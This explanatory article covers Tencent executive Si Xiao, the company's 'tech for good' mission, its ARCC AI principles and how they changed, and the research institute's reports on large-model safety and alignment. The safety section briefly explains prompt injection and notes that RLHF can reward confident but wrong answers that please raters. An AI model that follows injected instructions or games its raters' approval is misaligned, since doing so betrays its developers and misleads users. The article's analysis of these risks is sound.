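# Si Xiao of Tencent Research Institute on AI ethics and "tech for good"

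## Who is Si Xiao, and what does Tencent mean by "tech for good"?

Si Xiao (司晓), Jason Si in English, is a lawyer by training and a vice-president of Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns the messaging app WeChat. He is also dean of Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house body for research on industry, law and public policy. He elaborated four principles for AI on Tencent's behalf (that it should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable), and he has advised on how China should write an AI law. "Tech for good" (科技向善) is an older and looser idea that began as a research project at his institute and later became part of Tencent's mission statement.

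### A lawyer inside the company

Si earned his doctorate at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law and held senior posts at the internet companies NetEase and Xunlei before joining Tencent, according to a speaker's biography at Stanford Law School, where he was also a visiting scholar. He built much of his early reputation in copyright and internet law. He headed the Shenzhen Copyright Association, and an older profile, FOSI's *Jason Si*, lists him as both Tencent's vice general legal counsel and its director of public strategy research. So he seems to have come to AI ethics through the legal department.

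According to *Jason Si*, a biography from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's law faculty, he now has a broader job overseeing Tencent's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology. He also supervises graduate students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, edits the journal *Internet Frontiers* and sits on the council of the China Law Society.

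The institute is close to the people at Tencent who deal with the government and the press. Its chairman, Guo Kaitian, led its formation and has overseen the company's public policy, legal affairs and public relations since 2007, according to HKUST's *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*. The researchers work on law and policy, the digital society and the industrial economy. Tencent Research Institute's *《人机友好空间导则》* (2024), for example, gives guidelines for spaces that suit both people and machines. They also hold conferences. At one in May 2026, HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026), Si gave a keynote to over 300 people on how AI is changing the workplace.

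Si signs some of Tencent's statements on AI ethics himself. The institute publishes others under his direction, and the rest come from the company or from Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), its founder, chairman and chief executive. An essay Si signed is good evidence of what he was willing to argue in public. An institute report is weaker evidence, since a dean may publish things he would have put differently. A statement from Tencent or Ma is hardly evidence of Si's views at all.

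Even the signed texts come from a Tencent executive. Si's (2024) *Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice*, a survey of the field in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses Tencent's own family of AI models, Hunyuan, as its main example and reports breakthrough progress there. The title discloses the Tencent connection, but the survey is not an outsider's assessment. Tencent's policy advice raises the same worry. MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* reported that a 2020 Tencent white paper praised deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated fake images and video, as a highly creative technology and urged regulators to "be prudent". That advice may be sound, but it also suits a company that builds AI.

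Not everything the institute publishes is Tencent's position, however. Zhou Yu, an editor at the Chinese news site Huxiu, wrote in 2019 that the institute was relatively far from the centre of the company and could not represent it. (His essay is available in English in Schneider's *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy*.) Zhou's example was "tech for good", though Tencent adopted it within months of his essay.

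### From research project to mission

Tencent Research Institute dates the project from 2017. On its English page, *Tech for Good*, it describes the aim as to "develop and use technology for a good rather than bad purpose", which it divides into two parts. The first is that companies should release the potential of new technology so that it helps most people. The second is preventing misuse, which the institute treats as a matter of social responsibility in products and services. The work was modest and consisted of interviews, surveys, a yearly forum, studies of user behaviour and social impact, and an award.

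CUHK Law credits Si with initiating the project. It is less certain who came up with the phrase. According to Zhou, it circulated inside Tencent in 2017 and reached the public on January 20, 2018, at an institute event themed "Overload", where Zhang Zhidong (Tony Zhang), Tencent's former chief technology officer, gave a speech. The institute's page also opens with a quote from Zhang saying that tech for good is "product ability".

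Ma came to it later. Zhou thought that an article Ma wrote for The Economist's *The World in 2019* still treated the idea as little more than charity. In March 2019 he went a good deal further. As a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, he submitted a set of proposals on technology ethics, which Chen (2019), in *马化腾再谈“科技向善”*, set out for the news site Huanqiu:

- **Institutions.** The state should write ethical guidelines for new technologies. The regulators of each industry should draw up their own together with companies, academic bodies and the public, and support self-regulation through ethics reviews, industry bodies and standards. Abroad, China should push for a common global ethical framework for AI.
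- **Law.** China needed basic rules on collecting, using and protecting data, safety standards for AI applications, and action against new kinds of crime involving data and AI.
- **Education.** Ma wanted ethics teaching, a digital literacy plan for the whole population, more research across disciplines, and a regular channel between people who work on innovation and people who work on ethics.

These are much more concrete than the institute's definition. Ma asked for rules that would bind his own company, but he also wanted to leave a fair part of the work to the industry.

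On May 4, 2019, Ma declared "tech for social good" to be Tencent's mission and vision in a WeChat post. Pandaily's *Tencent's Pony Ma Declares Company's New Mission And Vision Statement* treated the declaration as official. Two days later, at a summit on digital China, Ma said more cautiously that he hoped it would become the mission. Tencent formally adopted its new mission and vision on November 11, the company's 21st anniversary, in *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019), which takes its title from them. The company wrote that technology is a tool, but using it for good is "a conscious choice". As examples of the benefits, it cited its charitable foundation, AI that helps doctors read medical images and AI that helps find abducted children. Ding (2019), in *Tencent Marks Anniversary by Touting Its Tech as Good for Society*, kept "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks when describing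 the search for children. On misuse, Tencent cited its limits on gaming by minors, which it had extended to all its games that year. Any game that failed to integrate with the system would close.

On April 19, 2021, Tencent made "sustainable social value innovation" part of the foundation of its corporate strategy, with tech for good as the mission behind it. Tencent's *责任升级 价值共生* (2021) presents this as a way to turn the effort of the pandemic year into something lasting. Ma promised 50 billion yuan for this work, about $7.7 billion at the time, according to Shine's *Tencent's big social welfare bid*.

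"AI for good" (AI向善) is the same idea applied to one technology. The phrase predates the chatbot boom. *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people* (Lau, 2019) describes how Seng Yee Lau, a senior Tencent executive, proposed it at a summit in Dubai in spring 2019. Tencent's social value report for 2024 has the phrase in its title, *AI向善 生态共创* (roughly "AI for good, building the ecosystem together"), but its explanation of the mission is still the one from 2019, about putting users first and building social responsibility into products. At Tencent's *S Summit 2025* (2025), a session on "AI for Good in Practice" included AI-enabled prosthetics, new mental health tools and a lightning prevention system from a team at State Grid, the Chinese power company. All of these fall under the half of the definition about spreading benefits.

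So does Tencent's online donation platform, which raised more than 36.7 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion) for over 138,000 projects between its launch in 2007 and October 2025, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The money came from 1.79 billion separate donations, averaging about 20 yuan each. Tencent's *向善力* (2020) puts the total at the end of 2019 at 7.6 billion yuan, so nearly four fifths of the money came after the change of mission, though this doesn't show that the new mission caused the increase. The total also measures what the platform collects from donors rather than what Tencent gives. And collecting donations doesn't test whether a company will keep the harder promise of giving up a profitable use of its technology.

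### Si's own argument

Si has argued for "tech for good" under his own name at least twice. On June 12, 2019, he published an essay in Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, calling for it to become a common principle of the digital society. In the passage that Zhou quotes, Si calls it "the unshirkable social responsibility of technology companies" and argues that companies that look for innovative solutions and keep creating value for users will do better in the next round of competition.

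He gave a fuller version two years later in *China Development Observation*, a magazine under the State Council's Development Research Center. Si (2021) begins with "social innovation", a term he traces to the management writer Peter Drucker, which means new ways to meet social needs that government and business have failed to meet by the usual means. He argues that digital technology suits this work better than earlier general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity, which tended towards centralisation and had no network effects. Digital tools are decentralised and become more useful as more people join, so they can lower the cost of public services and change how people cooperate. He treats "tech for good" as another name for this digital social innovation. He grants that the same tools have brought new problems, such as algorithmic discrimination and threats to privacy, and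 thinks that technology has to help solve these too.

Si then argues that companies could fill a gap in social innovation, which was long left mostly to non-profit organisations with too little money to copy and spread what worked. He addresses the apparent conflict with maximising profit through the economic idea of externalities, the effects of a company's conduct on other people that don't show up in its accounts. If managers consider those effects in their decisions, he argues, the company rebuilds its competitive advantage on a lasting basis. In practice, this means making social value part of the core business departments' work rather than leaving it to a separate charity office, which would have little say over products. His example is Tencent's own strategy, then three months old.

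Zhou had noticed in 2019 that Si no longer took care to separate tech for good from ordinary corporate social responsibility. By 2021 Si was separating them again, and said that corporate social innovation goes beyond corporate social responsibility. He still claimed that doing good is good for business. That is plausible for a donation platform or for technology that helps the elderly, where meeting a social need can also win users. It is less obvious for a game that earns more the longer a teenager plays, and Si doesn't work through a case where social good and profit conflict. He calls for government, companies and non-profits to work together, but doesn't say who would settle such a conflict.

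### Who decides what is good?

Most of the criticism targets that gap. Critics object that Tencent is defining "good" for itself at a time when it badly needs to look good. In an essay that TechNode's *China Voices Tencent for social good* (2019) dates to June 25, 2019, Zhou complained that the company had never given a full official explanation of "tech for good", and that its executives had drifted from talk of charity to talk of self-examination. He saw a strong "government relations" tendency in it from the start. He also doubted that Tencent wanted the burden of defining goodness, and thought the definition needed some basis outside the company. He suggested fair procedures for settling disputes between platforms and their users, an idea he took partly from a book on digital justice in a series of translations that Si had edited. An advantage of this proposal is that anyone can check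 whether users with complaints get a hearing.

Schneider, introducing the translation, was blunter about motive. By his account, Ma took up social responsibility when the Chinese authorities froze approvals for video games in 2018, which hurt Tencent's earnings. The dates only partly support this. The institute's project and Tencent's first limits on gaming by minors both began in 2017, before the freeze. Ma's legislative proposals, the new mission and the extension of the limits to every game came after it.

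The pattern repeated itself in 2021, when Tencent launched its social value strategy during Beijing's crackdown on the big technology companies. That July, Ma repeated the slogan at an AI conference in Shanghai but avoided mentioning the crackdown, the South China Morning Post reported in *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes 'tech for good' at Shanghai AI conference*. Li and Zhang (2025) make the most careful version of the criticism in *Technology for Good?*, drawing on documents and interviews with experts. They call Tencent an "institutional chameleon" that reorganised itself to keep its legitimacy as regulation tightened. They accept that the programmes have done some good, but find that the social value work is becoming a new line of business, built on the same social life it is supposed to support.

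Tencent doesn't really deny that last part. In *When Tech Meets Social Innovation*, Caitlyn Chen (2025), its head of sustainable social value, argues that a company that wants growth and resilience should integrate social innovation into its strategy. This is close to what Si wrote in 2021. The two sides agree on much of the description, but differ on whether a company with a commercial interest in a social problem will keep serving the people affected once doing so is no longer profitable. Tencent's published figures on money raised can't show whether it will.

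Tencent has a more specific reply on privacy. Its responsibility report for 2019 listed a dedicated privacy team, a risk assessment before each new product launch, staff training, encryption and controls that let users manage their own data. These are real commitments, but they all concern how Tencent itself handles data. Schneider complained instead that Tencent claimed not to store messages, yet the police clearly had access to chat records.

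The Chinese state also helps define what Tencent means by "good". The same report fits the company's social responsibility to the Communist Party's five-part plan for economic, political, cultural, social and ecological development. Si's 2021 essay quotes Xi Jinping, who had told China's leading scientists that May to foster a culture of 科技向善, which is also Tencent's slogan. Zhou wanted a standard from outside the company, and to a large extent the state now supplies one. That may do no harm in areas such as poverty relief or children's gaming, but with censorship, users might need protection from the state itself. Tencent has to remove what the authorities forbid, and its 2019 statement about knowing "what to do, and what not to do" doesn't mention censorship.

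## What do Tencent's four principles for AI require?

The four principles began as questions that Pony Ma asked in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on September 17, 2018. *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum* (Xu, 2018) reported the speech mostly as a warning about fraud and computer viruses. Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, a Chinese transcript of the conference speeches, has the questions in full. Ma asked whether AI could become knowable (可知), with algorithms that people can see into and explain. He asked whether it could be controllable (可控), so that it harms neither individuals nor humanity, and whether a specific person would still have to answer for its decisions. He also asked whether it could be available (可用) to as many people as possible, and whether it could be reliable (可靠), fixing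 its own flaws fast enough to be safe. He left all four questions unanswered and said he hoped to start people in the field thinking.

According to Tencent Research Institute, Si translated the questions into English and elaborated them as "ARCC" (available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable), pronounced like "ark". He said that AI needs an "ethical ark" to develop healthily, just as Noah's Ark saved human civilisation. He presented ARCC abroad in a May 2019 World Economic Forum essay, *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, which credits Ma with the framework. So the four headings are Ma's, and the detail under them comes from Si and his institute.

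### What each principle asks for

"Available" means, first, that people should have access to AI. Si says that half the world is still cut off from the digital revolution, and he wants AI to bring in people in developing areas, the elderly and the disabled. His example is Miying, Tencent's system for reading medical images. By his account, radiologists in hundreds of hospitals were working with it, and it had picked out hundreds of thousands of high-risk cases for experts to review. The institute also includes respect for dignity, rights and cultural diversity under this principle, and says that AI should add to human creativity.

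Fairness comes under the same heading, because Si thinks that "an available AI is a fair AI". Availability doesn't guarantee fairness, though, since a pricing algorithm can be open to everyone and still charge some people more, a complaint he mentions later in the same essay. He recommends "ethics by design", which means that developers look for bias and remove it while building a system. This method doesn't depend on his claim about availability. The institute wants the training data to be accurate, up to date, complete, relevant, unbiased and representative, and suggests impact assessments, algorithm audits and an ethics board.

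Neither text defines a fair result, which a developer has to do before anyone can test for bias. Si's example of unfairness is a Microsoft chatbot that began using vulgar language, which he blames on flawed data. But data can also become flawed after launch, when the work he describes is over.

"Reliable" means that developers test a system thoroughly before release and protect it against cyberattacks and unintended consequences. It also covers privacy. Si objects to companies that train AI on personal data without consent, and asks them to build in protection from the start. Both texts call for digital, physical and "political" security, but neither explains what "political" security is. According to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a German assessment of AI ethics in China, the Communist Party's vision of governance puts state control and political security ahead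 of individual rights. A Chinese reader would probably understand the term that way, though Si may have meant something narrower.

The "comprehensible" principle has the most detailed requirements. Si concedes that even the developers of a deep neural network can't see what happens between its input and its output. What the institute calls "differential transparency" would give regulators technical detail and users a plain explanation of a decision, while taking the company's intellectual property into account. Si doesn't ask companies to publish their algorithms. Users should also learn a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact. They should be able to challenge its decisions, and victims of harm should get relief. Although he is a Tencent executive, Si writes that companies "should be required" to give customers this information and that they shouldn't develop AI in secret.

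Companies owe explanations only "where appropriate", and the institute doesn't say who decides when that is, which weakens the requirement. An explanation that a customer can follow may also be a poor account of what the network did, and the customer can't tell. The institute also asks for audits, which would help with this.

"Controllable" means that humans "always" stay in charge, according to Si. The institute lists four parts: effective human control, benefits that substantially outweigh the risks, a boundary on where people may use AI, and a clause on AGI and ASI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and ASI is artificial superintelligence. The clause reads, "Ensure AGI/ASI that may appear in the future serves the interests of humanity". Its heading is "precautionary principle", a term best known from environmental law, where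 it lets authorities act against a serious danger before the science is certain.

In his essay, Si instead emphasizes that fear of AGI wiping out humanity shouldn't keep people from pursuing a better future with new technology, and he asks for precautions against "foreseeable risks". The clause itself specifies a result but no way to achieve it, such as a test that an AGI would have to pass or a person who could stop its release.

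A smaller difference could matter more. Benefits must outweigh "potential" risks in the essay, but "controllable" risks on the institute's page. Read literally, the page's wording allows a developer to ignore uncontrollable risks when weighing benefits against risks, and those are the risks that people who worry about AGI have in mind. This may just be loose English.

### The range of rules, and a self-driving car

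Si places ARCC at the mild end of what he calls a "spectrum of rules". This end covers social conventions, moral rules and self-regulation, including the AI principles of Google and Microsoft, the Asilomar principles that AI researchers drew up in California in 2017, and the ethics programme of the IEEE, an engineers' association. Binding standards and regulations come next, followed by criminal law for people who use AI maliciously. International law is at the far end, and Si gives the example of a proposed UN convention on lethal autonomous weapons.

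Si mentions self-driving cars repeatedly in the essay, though he never takes them through all four principles. He gives the most detail on reliability. Tencent was developing a "Level 3" system, in which the car drives itself in some conditions and a person must take over when alerted. The company had a licence to test on public roads in Shenzhen. Before getting it, Tencent had driven its cars for more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site. That was a sensible first step, but it is weak evidence of safety in traffic, since human drivers cover many millions of kilometres for every fatal crash, and Si doesn't present it as proof. He says no real self-driving car was in commercial use because the standards for certifying one didn't exist yet.

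His main example for "comprehensible" is a self-driving car crash. He warns that it may take years to find out why the algorithm failed. An investigator would need the car's technical records, and the owner would need to know beforehand what the car can't do. The family of a victim, such as the pedestrian an Uber test car killed in Arizona, would want an explanation, a way to dispute it and compensation.

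The other two principles need some extrapolation. An available car would serve people who can't drive, including many elderly and disabled people, and a fair one would recognise every kind of pedestrian equally well. Control is harder to apply because at Level 3 it depends on a human who may have stopped paying attention when they need to take over. A limit on where the car may drive itself is probably more useful than a promise that the driver is in charge. The test of benefits against risks is also hard to apply, because the owner gets most of the benefit and a pedestrian bears part of the risk.

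In Si's range, Tencent's own checks are self-regulation. The licence and the missing certification standards are regulation, and criminal law would deal with someone who hacked a car to hurt people. International law is less relevant here, apart from existing road traffic treaties. Si's team had written a policy report on self-driving cars that year and found that many countries were making laws both to encourage and to regulate them. He doesn't list civil liability, the law that a crash victim would normally use to get compensation, although relief for victims is one of ARCC's requirements.

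### What changed by April 2020

The institute's slides from the following year, Tencent Research Institute's *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), keep the four principles and most of the points under them. Some of the wording is different:

| Point | 2019 wording | April 2020 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of security | Digital, physical and political | Digital, physical and social |
| Heading of the AGI clause | "Precautionary principle" | "Precautionary measures" |
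| Responsibility | No separate point | "Human takes responsibility for AI" |
| What users get | Explanation rather than "technological transparency" | Explanation rather than the complete algorithm or every step taken |
| Reasons to limit transparency | Intellectual property, technical features, technical literacy | The same, plus data privacy and safety |
| Check on bias | Ethical board, among others | Ethical review, among others |

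The sentence on AGI is the same in both versions, and Si had already used the phrase "precautionary measures" in his 2019 essay. But "measures" is a weaker heading because it has no established legal meaning.

The new line on responsibility brings back part of Ma's question from 2018. Ma had asked about a specific person, but the slides have only the word "human", so a company could accept the line without naming anyone.

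The slides also expand ethics by design from a way to deal with bias, its role in 2019, to the general route to "value-aligned" AI. It covers users' wellbeing, their rights and their right to know what a system does. The institute's example of a suitable technique is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while the raw data stay on each device.

### Tencent's current principles

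Tencent still named the four principles in April 2025, in Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2024*. A year later it had a different list. According to Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026), the company formalised its commitment to "Responsible AI principles" during 2025. There are five, which Tencent also publishes on its website:

1. AI should always serve humanity, in line with the company's "tech for good" mission.
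2. Tencent manages risks to privacy, data security and fairness, and works to prevent misuse.
3. It sets "safety red lines" and has a process for finding and handling hazards, from research through to operation.
4. It tells users what its AI can and can't do, with explanations or labels.
5. It works with others on technical standards and responsible deployment.

The AI chapter of the new report doesn't mention the four older principles as a set. The second and third new principles include much of "reliable", along with fairness, and the fourth includes the duty to tell users about a system's limits. Ethics by design is no longer on the list, but it is still part of the practice the chapter describes, where Tencent says it deals with privacy, misuse and bias "from the earliest design stages".

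Other parts of ARCC have no counterpart among the five new principles, including the right to challenge a decision, relief for victims, human responsibility, and the clause on AGI. Wide access and human control remain only to the extent that "serve humanity" covers them. The new principles also differ in form, since four of the five describe what Tencent does, while ARCC described what AI should be like. That should make them easier to check, but it also makes them read more like a report on good conduct than a set of demands.

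Tencent has more procedures for applying the principles than it did in 2019. An AI Technical Committee, made up of technical leads from the business groups, assesses the security of AI projects and oversees working groups on evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms. Technical, security, operational and legal staff review each product together before launch. Afterwards, automated monitoring and manual sampling track its accuracy, stability and fairness, which partly addresses the concern about data going bad after release. Tencent also has teams attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Its cloud business holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate is evidence of an auditable process, but it doesn't show that any particular model is fair or safe.

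### How far do the principles bind?

In 2021 MERICS judged Tencent's principles the most detailed from any Chinese company at that point. It also found that few companies had turned such commitments into concrete procedures, and that it was unclear whether the principles changed anything inside the companies.

Tencent has since answered part of this criticism. In its report for 2023, it wrote that the committee's working groups "must follow" its AI governance principles, and it described an approval system for new generative AI products. The investor Federated Hermes reports that a 2023 policy on AI data security is mandatory for all of Tencent's businesses and is guided by the four ARCC principles.

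The people who check compliance mostly work for Tencent, however, and the committee's members come from the groups that build the products. They know the systems well but have reasons to want a launch to go ahead. None of the AI chapters in Tencent's reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 gives the number of products that a review delayed or stopped, a figure that would be better evidence than another description of the process.

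Outside checks on Tencent's AI apply standards set by others. Its Hunyuan model passed a Chinese test of compliance with national standards for large models in December 2023 and a security evaluation in May 2024. In December 2024, Tencent signed a set of safety commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of the state-linked research academy CAICT. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) classes the commitments as self-regulation and lists safety teams, rigorous model testing and more transparency among them.

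According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, seventeen companies signed the Chinese commitments, which closely follow those that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. The Seoul commitments had lacked broad Chinese support, although their creators had approached Chinese companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Signing the Chinese version therefore brought Tencent closer to international practice, but the commitments are voluntary.

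CAICT also tests models for safety. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that most of CAICT's published results are anonymous. The results CAICT released in July 2025 covered 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, but none from Tencent.

It is also unclear what would violate the principles. ARCC requires that performance meet "reasonable expectations" and that benefits "substantially" exceed risks, but sets no threshold for either. The newer list has red lines, which could be an improvement, but Tencent doesn't define them in the principles or the accompanying chapter, so an outsider can't tell whether the company has crossed one.

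Conflicts between principles are harder still. Tencent releases some of its models openly and says this makes AI more accessible, which fits "available". But once people have downloaded a model, Tencent can't take it back or watch how they use it, which makes the model less "controllable". A chatbot that avoids political questions may serve "political security", which comes under "reliable", but limit the freedom of expression and information that the institute lists under "comprehensible".

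ARCC doesn't rank its principles for such cases. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, offered at least the start of a ranking at the same 2018 conference. He called safety and controllability the highest principle of AI, according to the Fujian University of Technology transcript. That wouldn't settle every dispute, but a product team would know which principle to put first.

Si never claimed that ARCC was enough, and his institute's page includes the line "ethics is just the beginning". The penalties and outside inspectors that the principles lack are supposed to come from binding rules further along the range. This is a fair answer to the complaint that ARCC can't be enforced. It is a weaker answer to the problem of conflicts between the principles, because whoever writes the binding rules will have to decide which principle takes priority, and ARCC offers no guidance on that.

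Laws can make ethical principles more specific and easier to enforce. In his essay, Si asked companies to give users clear information but did not say what form it should take. China now has specific rules on labelling AI-generated content, and Tencent says it follows them by attaching both visible and hidden labels to what its systems produce. If a label is missing, a regulator can cite the rule Tencent has broken.

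## What have Si and his institute said about the safety and social effects of large models?

Si wrote about ARCC mainly with medical imaging and self-driving cars in mind. Large models are a harder case because they learn from very large amounts of data and can do many different jobs, so their developers can't foresee everything people will ask of them. In January 2024 Si's institute published a report on this problem, *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024*. The institute wrote it with Tencent's Hunyuan team, the company's Zhuque security lab, a school of Tsinghua University and a laboratory at Zhejiang University, according to ChinAI (2024), a newsletter of translations from Chinese. Organisations signed the report rather than individuals, so it is only weak evidence of Si's own views.

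Si wrote under his own name about six months later, in the first of three prefaces to Tencent Research Institute's *2024大模型十大趋势* ("Ten trends in large models for 2024", 2024). He calls large models an "external brain" (外脑), and most of the preface is about what people will gain from having one. He discusses safety in one sentence, where he describes aligning humans and machines as the core issue in keeping large models safe and governing them. Cao Jianfeng gives the argument for this in the last chapter.

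### Protecting the model from attackers

Much of the January report is about ordinary computer security. Anderson (2024) summarised its advice in *Tencent Report*, an article for the news site Blockchain.News. While developing a model, the company should protect the source code and its engineers' systems. Before launch, it should harden each layer between the user and the model: the software on the user's device, the connection, the service itself and the machines it runs on. After launch, it should prioritise whatever outsiders can reach, such as web pages, apps, programming interfaces and the "mini-programs" that run inside other apps.

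These measures can stop a thief from copying the model or reading customers' data, but they do little about a user who talks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, because that user has legitimate access. The institute did include attacks of this kind. As ChinAI later pointed out, it highlighted the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of ten critical weaknesses in large language models. The best-known is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them instead of its developer's.

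The emphasis on security probably comes partly from the co-authors at Tencent Zhuque Lab. The lab has worked on attacking and defending AI systems since 2019, and reports that it has helped Nvidia, Google and Microsoft fix serious vulnerabilities. The institute could therefore draw on specialists in breaking into AI systems, whom it lacked when it was writing about principles.

### Four ways to align a model

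The other large subject is value alignment (价值对齐), which Ding (2024) covers in the newsletter issue *ChinAI #254*. The institute defines it as bringing an AI system's behaviour and objectives into line with human values, preferences, ethical principles and intentions. These can conflict, as when a user intends to write a fraudulent email and an aligned model should refuse to help. Cao's version in the trends report is narrower and easier to apply. He wants assistants that are safe, honest, useful and harmless, though these goals can also conflict, since a model that refuses every awkward question is harmless but not very useful.

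The January report names four approaches, according to Anderson: reinforcement learning from human feedback, scalable supervision, intervention in the training data, and explainable AI. Cao concentrates on the first, usually shortened to RLHF, and calls it a "bottom-up" method because the model picks up values from many individual human judgements. It works like this:

1. Developers train a model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples that reflect the values they want.
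2. Human trainers score the model's answers. Developers normally use these scores to train a second model, which learns to predict how a person would rate an answer.
3. The first model writes many more answers and the second one rates them. An algorithm adjusts the first model so that it becomes more likely to produce the kind of answer that scores well.
4. The developers collect fresh ratings and repeat the process.

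The model learns to give answers its raters approve of, which aren't always true. If a rater can't tell that a confident answer is wrong and gives it a good score, the model learns to give more answers like it.

Scalable supervision is meant for work that people can't judge unaided. Suppose a model writes a program too long for anyone to read closely. A second model flags lines that may contain mistakes, a person checks only those lines, and the developers use the person's verdict as the training signal. This extends human judgement considerably, but it depends on the second model, which may share the first's blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both on the same data.

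Developers can also intervene earlier, by finding false, abusive or lopsided material in the training data and removing it, relabeling it or balancing it with better examples before training. Si's "ethics by design" already called for something similar. This costs much less than retraining a finished model, but a filter can only catch problems that its designers thought of. Removing too much also causes problems, since a model trained without any examples of scams will be bad at warning people about them.

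Explainable AI addresses a different problem, that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons. Researchers look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the answer changes as they expected. If it does, they have some evidence that the pattern helped to cause the answer. This comes closest to the "comprehensible" principle in ARCC. But it is more a way to inspect a model than to improve it, and finding one cause of an answer doesn't rule out others.

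Cao adds a "top-down" method from the American company Anthropic, called constitutional AI. Developers write a set of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and these choices replace human ratings in the reinforcement learning. The method needs far fewer human raters, and outsiders can read the principles and object to them. But somebody still has to write the principles, so Zhou Yu's question about who defines "good" for Tencent applies here too. Cao doesn't discuss who should decide.

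Si sees alignment as the way to control much stronger future systems, including AGI. That goes further than ARCC, which offered no method. But RLHF, the method he explains most fully, is weakest when a model knows more than the people rating it, so scalable supervision matters more to his argument than the attention he gives it suggests.

### Figures for GPT-4, but none for Hunyuan

Cao's main evidence that alignment works comes from OpenAI's GPT-4. He writes that after RLHF, GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on tests of truthfulness and was 82% less likely to respond to requests for forbidden content. He also mentions that OpenAI added a safety reward signal during training to reduce harmful output.

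The improvement is large, but these figures compare two different models, and some of the gain in truthfulness may come from GPT-4 being more capable than GPT-3.5. Comparing GPT-4 before and after RLHF would test the method better. The figure for forbidden requests is more convincing, since greater capability alone wouldn't teach a model to refuse. Neither figure measures how well the model resists repeated attempts to get around its safeguards.

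Cao says Tencent tests how its own model, Hunyuan, responds to risky prompts, runs exercises in which a "blue army" (a "red team" in English) attacks it, protects its source code and looks for vulnerabilities in its infrastructure. He says the company also keeps improving its safeguards from a model's design to its retirement, and helps to write national and industry standards. He concludes that Hunyuan already has a fairly complete "matrix" of safety capabilities. He doesn't report how often the attackers succeeded or what Tencent changed afterwards, and he gives no figure comparable to the 82%.

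The trends report contains a fair amount about how widely Tencent uses its models but almost nothing about how often they go wrong. In another preface to the report, Wu Yunsheng, a vice-president of Tencent Cloud, writes that the company had tested Hunyuan in more than 600 internal businesses and scenarios, and that its industry models were in use in over 20 industries. Use on that scale produces plenty of material for a safety record.

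The chapter also says more about when American companies would stop a release than about when Tencent would. Cao explains that Anthropic and OpenAI assess each more advanced model and hold it back if the risk is above a set threshold. His example is Claude 3, which Anthropic released to the public because it had placed the model at the second level of its own safety scale. He clearly approves of this approach, but mentions no threshold at which Tencent would hold back Hunyuan.

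He also argues that safety gives a company an edge over its competitors. This is Si's old claim that doing good is good for business. The argument is fairly strong for ordinary faults, because customers notice when a chatbot insults them or invents facts. It is weaker for rare disasters, because a company that skips an expensive test may suffer nothing for years, and many of the people harmed in a disaster won't be its customers. Cao asks the state to encourage alignment through policy guidelines, industry standards and technical norms, which would help with this problem if they applied to every company.

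Tencent Research Institute counted more than 50 Chinese organisations that had openly released models. Yuan Xiaohui's chapter on open source rightly argues that openness is good for safety because engineers, ethicists and lawyers can examine a model together. But Yuan doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk that anyone can download a model and undo much of the effect of RLHF with a modest amount of retraining.

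### Machines as company

Cao sorts the social risks of AI by what people hand over to it. They hand over decisions, which leads to problems such as discrimination, confident errors and unemployment. They may also hand over part of their emotional lives, so that real ties between people weaken or disappear. AI combined with brain implants might also alter human beings themselves, and Cao asks whether this would create a new kind of inequality. Outside this scheme, he mentions deepfakes, energy use and the danger that people lose control of AI altogether.

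He answers only the question about emotions with a rule. The first principle, he writes, is that interactions between humans and AI must promote human connection and social solidarity. A companion app that keeps a lonely person talking until two in the morning would fail this demanding standard, even if the person enjoyed the conversation.

In his preface to the same report, Si is much more positive about AI companionship. He describes AI as a future "emotional external brain", and praises chatbots that offer counselling at any hour and smart toys that teach children to understand feelings. He expects AI to bring people more companionship and comfort. His one reservation is about digital copies of dead relatives, which he acknowledges raise many legal and ethical challenges. He doesn't mention Cao's worry that AI companionship might replace the company of other people.

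Si and Cao could both be right. A counselling chatbot may help someone who has nobody to talk to and harm someone who would otherwise have called a friend. Finding out which happens more often would require a study that follows users over time to see whether they end up with more or less human contact, and the trends report doesn't include one.

It does have a chapter by Bai Huitian on the market for AI companions, which shows the commercial incentives. Bai counts ten companion products in a list of the 50 leading AI products from March 2024, up from two the previous September, and puts visits to one of them, Character.ai, at over 200 million a month. Bai writes that once developers solve the problem of long-term memory, users will become more dependent on AI and attached to it. Bai presents this as an advantage, but a paragraph later lists psychological dependence among the ethical problems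 that need attention. Bai also predicts that the market will spread from young people to every age group, including schoolchildren.

If Tencent built such a product, it would have to choose between these two views of dependence. Under Cao's principle, the product team would need to measure whether users were seeing less of other people and, if so, accept a less absorbing product.

### Super-producers and super teams

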